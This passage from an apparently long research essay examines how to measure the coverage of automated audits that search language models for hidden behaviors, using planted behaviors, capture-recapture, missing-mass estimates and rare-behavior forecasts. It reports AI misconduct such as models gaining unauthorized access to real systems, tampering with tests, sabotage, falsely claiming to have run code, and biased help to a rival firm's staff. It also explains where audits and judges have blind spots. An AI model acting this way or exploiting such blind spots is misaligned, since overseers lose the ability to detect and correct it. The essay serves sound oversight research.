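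Running the search more often doesn't make up for having few planted behaviors. Each AuditBench tool had 896 runs, which is enough to measure how often it finds these particular behaviors, but there are only 14 of them. The sabotage audit had only three, and finding all three gives an interval from 44% to 100%.

Planting one behavior per model may also make the test too easy, because a real model could have dozens. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) measures how well language models find security flaws in code files with one to nine flaws each. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. Models tended to stop after finding a few. Reading a file is different from questioning a model, but a searcher that stops at the first striking behavior would also miss the rest, and AuditBench wouldn't reveal this.

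### Behaviors that someone could already name

The main objection to these tests is that somebody has to think of a behavior before planting it. Developers most want to know about behaviors that nobody has thought of, and these may be harder to find for that reason. Nobody can draw a random sample of natural behaviors instead, because that would require the list the search is supposed to produce.

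One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behavior that closely resembles finding F, the weaker help for a rival firm's staff. The default agent rarely found this behavior. When the agent could have the target write user messages in batches, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. That tendency probably came from the training data used to plant the behavior. If F had arisen by accident, the target might have no particular tendency to write as the rival's staff.

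Developers can partly address the objection by planting the same behavior in several ways and checking whether the detection rate holds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activations still did much better on some models than on others. The behavior was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into the data for the model's original training than when they added it afterwards.

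This suggests that the usual methods make planted behaviors too easy to find, at least for tools that look inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this. But planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behavior often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one activation-reading tool did better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They recommend checking that a model with a planted behavior still chats and reasons like the original. That would make the test more realistic, but it doesn't help with behaviors that nobody has named.

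Developers can also keep the planted behaviors secret from the people who design the search, who might otherwise tune it to find them. AuditBench does this only in part, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviors, and included those behaviors in the overall results. The models are now public, so designers of later searches can look up the planted behaviors. An outside group could plant new behaviors and reveal them only after the search. Outsiders may well think of behaviors that the developer would not, though they too can plant only what they can describe.

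Flaws that arose naturally and were discovered later avoid this limit. AuditBench produced one by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for side effects, they found that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from KTO-trained models. Faulty training data caused it: an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Correcting the data reduced the rate in the worst-affected model from 66.3% to 0.6%. Because nobody chose this flaw, a new search of the faulty models would be a fair test.

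Anthropic has described a more serious miss. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, which it had found through an agentic search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. The search targeted a known kind of behavior but didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Planting a behavior in a model wouldn't test for this gap in coverage, but planting a transcript in the archive might.

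Even natural flaws are a biased sample, because someone has already found each of them. A search that finds them all could still miss the kind that stays hidden for years.

### Capture-recapture

Developers can also compare two searches of the same model without planting anything. Ecologists do something similar when they catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many in a second catch have marks. Software engineers use the method with two reviewers. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, it needs only the number of defects that each reviewer alone found and the number both found.

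Suppose one searcher finds 30 categories of behavior and another finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first searcher found 18 of the second's 24 categories, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all categories, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

Together the searchers found 36 categories, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate depends on matching the categories correctly. If a judge fails to recognize three of the 18 matches, the estimated total rises to 48.

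A standard formula gives the estimate a statistical error of about three categories, but the actual error can be much larger. Suppose the target has 20 more categories that neither searcher can reach, perhaps because both read one conversation at a time. These categories don't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate stays at 40 while the true total is 60. Coverage appears to be 90% (36 of 40) but is actually 60% (36 of 60).

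The estimate can be too low even when every category is within reach. If the searchers find a given category with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the bars stand for averages over all N categories, the estimate tends toward

$$\hat N \approx N \cdot \frac{\overline{p_A}\;\overline{p_B}}{\overline{p_A\,p_B}}$$

Suppose each searcher has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 easy categories and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. Each searcher finds about 30 categories, and about 25 of these are found by both, which gives an estimated total of about 37 categories when there are actually 60. The estimate is too low because the same categories were hard for both searchers, even though neither influenced the other.

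If the searchers specialize in different behaviors, their findings share few categories and the estimate is too high. The same happens if the developer shows one searcher's findings to the other and tells it to look elsewhere. The second searcher should therefore start without the first one's findings, even though it will spend much of its time rediscovering known behaviors.

Statisticians have developed versions of the estimate for unequal chances of detection. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether these chances vary between bugs, between testers or both. In its worked example, six samples of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the estimated total is 24. These versions generally need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number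 of inspectors for suitable estimates. No formula can correct for categories that every searcher misses. When two searchers probably share blind spots, "at least about 40" is a safer conclusion than "about 40".

### How different the searchers need to be

Using a model from another company as the second searcher may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of different human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough estimates of quantities. At that level, 30 answers from different models contain about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

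The evidence on which models to pair is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an architecture, and also when both are accurate. The study of rough estimates found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. All these results concern wrong answers, so they may not apply to missed behaviors. Some of the correlation may come from questions that are hard for every model, but shared difficulty lowers a capture-recapture estimate whatever its cause.

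Changing the tools may matter as much as changing the model. In AuditBench, the same agent found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs by chatting alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri summaries. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 runs by chatting alone and in 37 with Petri summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviors to illustrate the contrast, so the overall difference is probably smaller.

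Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a method that has little in common with a search through prompts. They train the target on examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small fraction of its trainable parameters change. The idea is that a model that already has the behavior needs less change to show it widely. They divide the behavior score after this limited training by the score after training all the trainable parameters:

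$$R = \frac{\text{score after limited training}}{\text{score after full training}}$$

An earlier search by other researchers found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, which is much like finding C. It found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviors, so the two methods agreed on all three.

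Limited training can't replace a second search, because it works only for behaviors that someone can supply examples of, and its error rates are unknown. But a developer could use it to check some of the behaviors that both searchers missed, which capture-recapture can't do.

Planted behaviors can also show whether two searchers tend to miss the same things. Suppose one finds 10 of 14 planted behaviors and the other finds eight. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect both to miss about 1.7 behaviors (4 × 6 / 14), and the chance that the second searcher would miss all four that the first missed would be about 1.5%. If that happened, the developer should expect capture-recapture to underestimate the total. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for wrong answers, checking how often two models make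 the same mistake against an expected rate.

### People as the second searcher

People's forecasting errors are less alike, but that figure compares people with each other. It doesn't show whether people and language models miss the same behaviors, so it isn't enough reason to choose people as the second searcher.

The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' audit read the automated system's transcripts, and so could notice sabotage that the summaries had left out but could not find a behavior that appeared in none of the transcripts. Capture-recapture requires a second, independent search, for which people would have to write their own scenarios without seeing the automated results.

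They would also be much slower. A person who holds 50 conversations a day would need about three months to reach 5,000, so they would miss most rare behaviors. People may be better at noticing subtle failures in work they know well, such as advice that a nurse or an accountant would recognize as slightly wrong. Their blind spots would then differ from an automated searcher's, though probably not completely. Both could miss Finding F, because it shows up only when someone compares conversations.

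## What coverage can mean when the set of behaviors has no limit

Planted behaviors and second searchers can reveal gaps in a search, but neither gives a total to measure the search against. A language model accepts any text, so there is no obvious limit to the situations in which it could do something notable. Kennedy and colleagues describe coverage as the main aim of red teaming, but say that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Researchers still dispute whether a search of an unlimited set can have coverage at all.

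Some argue that coverage can't be measured when the set of behaviors has no limit, because a percentage needs a total. Software engineers have made similar objections for decades, and *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) collects several. Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, never their absence. Rushby's explanation, from 1992, was that software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so a test gives information only about the case tested. By contrast, engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior changes smoothly between them. Language models seem to have the same problem as software, since a change of language or format can be enough to bring out a behavior.

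Others reply that a statistical estimate needs only random draws from some source of inputs, not smoothness. Böhme points out that a tester can estimate the chance that the next draw belongs to a known category without knowing how many categories exist.

Critics often object that a program can have a branch so rare that no realistic test would reach it. Böhme responds that the estimators make no assumption about how rare a behavior can be, and that typical programs don't have such branches. His first point is correct, because a branch with almost no probability adds almost nothing to the missing mass, but that branch is the one the critics are worried about. His second point is weaker for language models, since a developer can train one to misbehave only when a particular company is mentioned.

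The two sides are largely answering different questions. Rushby wanted to know whether an untested case is safe, and no sample can settle that. Böhme estimates how often more testing of the same kind would turn up something new, and a sample is enough to do that within some error.

### Why a count fails and a share survives

Coverage can be well defined even when the list of behavior categories never ends, if it is measured as the share of all findings that belong to the categories found so far. Suppose the first category makes up half of all findings, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on without end. A search that has found the first ten has found 0% of the infinite list, but those ten categories account for 99.9% of all findings.

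In real searches, the probabilities are also unknown, so the findings alone support a lower bound on the number of categories but no upper bound. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, study upper limits on the odds that a category goes undetected. They prove that a method whose limit must be correct 95% of the time for every possible population has to give an infinite limit at least 95% of the time. A slightly weaker result holds for the number of categories itself.

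One of Mao and Lindsay's examples shows the practical difference. Biologists had sequenced 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 different genes, 1,434 of which appeared only once. Mao and Lindsay apply several formulas to these data and get estimates of the total number of genes ranging from about 4,100 to about 10,000, except for one formula that gives about minus 700. The estimated missing mass for the same data is 1,434/2,586, or 55%, with a standard error of only about 1.7 percentage points.

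The missing mass also has a limited tendency to jump upward by chance. If M is its value after n independent draws and E[M] is its average over many such searches, a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives

$$\Pr\big[M \ge E[M] + \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$$

for any source whatever. With 200 findings, there is at most a 5% chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by more than about 12 points, whether there are 50 categories or infinitely many.

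These results concern error in percentage points. For proportional error, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, show that no estimator can be accurate for every source, however many findings it has. They modify the halving example by splitting each rare category into two parts, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters, and leave open which part is larger. Two sources can then produce identical findings even though one has a missing mass 40% larger than the other's. The proportional error they guarantee is small and has a low probability, and the Good-Turing estimate does become proportionally accurate if rare categories are plentiful enough, but nobody has shown that behaviors follow such a pattern. A developer can therefore defend "about 8%" much more easily than "about 0.01%". With 200 findings, the smallest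 Good-Turing estimate above zero is 0.5%.

The share doesn't show how many categories remain, what they are or how much harm they do. It also leaves out any behavior the judge can't recognize. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges without registering it as a failure, so the statistical guarantees hold only for the kinds of failure the checker can detect. Finding F (the weaker help for a rival firm's staff) could occur in a thousand transcripts without the judge noticing it, and the estimate could still be accurate for the behaviors the judge does recognize.

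### Search inputs and real use

A searcher told to look for sabotage will write many scenarios that invite it, though few users ever do. It may write almost no requests for help with a wedding speech, which users often make. A category can therefore be common in the search and rare in use, or the reverse.

Let q_c be the probability that a finding from the search belongs to category c, and p_c the same probability for notable behavior in real use. The share of real cases that belong to categories the search hasn't found is

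$$\sum_{c\ \text{unseen}} p_c \;=\; \sum_{c\ \text{unseen}} q_c \cdot \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If the search has a missing mass of 8% and its unseen categories are a tenth as common in use as in the search, they make up 0.8% of behavior in use. If they are five times as common in use, they make up 40%. A developer can estimate this ratio for a known category by looking for it in usage logs, but not for a category that nobody has seen.

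In principle, the developer could correct for this by weighting each singleton by how much more likely users are than the searcher to write that input. The weighted singletons would then stand in for the unseen categories. But nobody can calculate that ratio reliably for a scenario with a made-up company and thirty turns of conversation. The correction also fails for inputs that users write and the searcher never would, since no finding represents them.

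The alternative is to make the search inputs resemble real ones from the start. Rahn and colleagues partly do this in their work on abstractive red-teaming, which they summarized in March 2026. They look for kinds of query, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, because users may never repeat an exact prompt that causes a violation but will probably keep writing queries of the same kind. A kind of query matters in use if it often leads to violations and makes up even a small part of the traffic, or if it rarely leads to them but is very common.

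To keep the queries realistic, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets and had a language model describe each one's topic, tone and format. They trained one model to produce such descriptions and another to write queries that fit them. One of their two search algorithms then uses reinforcement learning to improve the first model's choice of descriptions. It doesn't change the second model, so the queries still read like something a user might type. A filter can also rule out queries that openly ask for bad behavior.

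The results include failures that a list of attacks would probably miss. When asked for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance money. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described a childhood in China as its own.

This addresses only part of the problem. The public datasets may differ from a given product's traffic, and Rahn and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation, so their queries are weak evidence about long tasks with tools. They also don't report how much traffic falls under the descriptions they found. The one for car businesses specifies a minimalist style, a list format, exactly ten items and short descriptions, so few users may ever write a query that matches it.

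The search also deliberately moves away from ordinary use. For Llama 3.1 8B and the principle against AI supremacy, the best description from random sampling had an average violation score of 2.87, while the best from the two algorithms scored 11.7 and 10.9. The algorithms are therefore good at finding failures, but their findings are not a random sample of what users would see. The random baseline is more useful for estimating coverage. Rahn and colleagues describe it as akin to "simulating a deployment", and each run had a budget of 102,400 queries. A developer could confirm and sort the violations from such a run and count the singletons. Because the baseline draws 16 queries for each description, it would be safer to count how many descriptions produced each behavior.

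### Findings in the wrong category

The estimates also assume that the judge sorted the findings correctly. The earlier example had 16 singletons among 200 findings, which gave an estimated missing mass of 8%. If the judge mistakes ten reworded repeats of common behaviors for new behaviors and gives each its own category, there are 26 singletons and the estimate rises to 13%. If the judge instead merges ten real singletons into common categories, only six are left and the estimate falls to 3%.

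| How the judge sorts the findings | Categories | Singletons | Missing mass | Chao's lower bound | Categories found, as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 40 | 16 | 8% | 56 | 71% |
| Ten repeats filed as new | 50 | 26 | 13% | about 92 | 54% |
| Ten singletons merged | 30 | 6 | 3% | about 32 | 93% |

In the last row, the supposed lower bound on the total number of categories is below the 40 that the search has already found. The search also looks nearly finished, although the judge has hidden a quarter of its discoveries.

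Both mistakes involve ten findings, but the first is much easier to make. It requires misfiling only about 5% of the 184 findings that belong to repeated categories, while the second requires misfiling ten of the 16 singletons. Unless a judge strongly tends to merge, we should expect the estimate to be too high more often than too low.

A longer search won't correct an estimate of missing mass that the judge's mistakes have inflated. If the judge keeps wrongly giving 5% of all findings each a category of its own, the estimate will stay at about 5% or more even after the search has found everything it can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. More attempts reduce the random variation in the rate but don't correct a judge that applies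 the wrong standard.

Every coverage figure therefore includes the errors of the method used to judge which behaviors are new. Embedding distances tend to make a search look less complete than it is, and a fixed list without a "none of these" option tends to make it look more complete.

The example has only 26 singletons, so checking them by hand to remove the first kind of error takes little work. The second kind is harder to find because the merged singletons are scattered among the other 194 findings. A person could re-sort a random sample of those findings and use the error rate to adjust the estimate.

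### Rare behaviors and severe ones

Missing mass weights each behavior by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm it does. A missing mass of 0.001% that includes helping someone make a weapon can therefore matter more than one of 8% that consists entirely of odd formatting. If a behavior occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a search of 5,000 similar conversations has about a 95% chance of missing it, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

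A developer could estimate the average harm from unseen categories by adding up the severity of the singletons instead of counting them. But the sum can reflect only the kinds of harm that appeared in the sample, so it could miss a single unseen behavior severe enough to outweigh all the others.

A different approach is to name the severe behaviors in advance and forecast each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this (they are a different team from the one behind AutoElicit). They begin by estimating an elicitation probability p for each test query, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior. A model might refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a p of one in 10,000. They then convert each probability into a score:

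$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

$$\psi(n) \approx a + b\log n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to many more queries. They can therefore forecast that some query will reliably produce a behavior even if no query in the test did.

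They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 queries each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Their errors were smaller when they forecast how often models with different system messages would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

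The forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the line. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate extreme tails with proportional accuracy for every distribution, so every forecast needs some assumption. Jones and colleagues tested theirs on jumps of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold jump. They also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and leave the effect of a difference between the two to later work.

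A more basic limit is that someone has to name the behavior. The calculation needs a yes-or-no check on every reply, such as whether it contains a key ingredient. It extrapolates the rate of that behavior and gives no evidence about whether some unnamed behavior exists. A developer could try checking for "anything not on the list", but the judge would have to recognize such behavior, and at least some test queries would need a measurable chance of producing it. Forecasts and coverage estimates are therefore best used together, with a forecast for each severe behavior that people have thought of and the missing mass for the rest, although the missing mass ignores severity.

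All these figures also go out of date when the model's access or training changes. A model that can't edit files can't tamper with a test (finding E), but it might once it can edit them. New training can make a rare behavior common or create a new one. An estimate for last month's model is some evidence about this month's, but the theorems no longer apply.

### How to state a coverage figure

A defensible coverage statement names the searcher, the source of inputs, the grain, the number of findings, the estimate and its error. It should also identify the version of the target model and the tools it had. Here is an invented example:

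> A searcher built on model X wrote 5,000 scenarios to test the June version of model Y, which had access to files and email. Each scenario was based on a different request drawn at random from last month's customer logs, and the searcher did not see its earlier findings. Testers confirmed 200 findings and sorted them into 40 categories, putting two findings in the same category if customers would need the same warning about both. About 8% of further findings from this search would belong to a new category. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 2% to 14%, and sorting errors could move the estimate by another five percentage points in either direction.

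The 92% is a share of further findings from this search, so it would be wrong to say that the search covered 92% of the model's behaviors.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask for similar details before comparing two attack success rates: what counts as success, which distribution of requests the rate refers to, and the conditions of the attacks. Without these, they argue, a comparison can be like comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Coverage figures need at least as much detail, because they also depend on how finely the testers divide behaviors. If a second developer reports a missing mass of 4% but divides behaviors more coarsely, nobody can tell which search was more thorough.

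Serious risks can go undetected even when a coverage statement is careful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They add that red teams often miss flaws, especially when their access or resources are limited, and that results depend on the team's members, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. A coverage statement records most of these conditions, so readers can judge how much an absence of findings should reassure them.

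In the invented example, suppose that none of the 5,000 transcripts contained sabotage and that the judge would have recognized it. At 95% confidence, sabotage could still occur in up to 0.06% of such conversations. If the product handles a million of them a day, up to 600 a day could contain sabotage.
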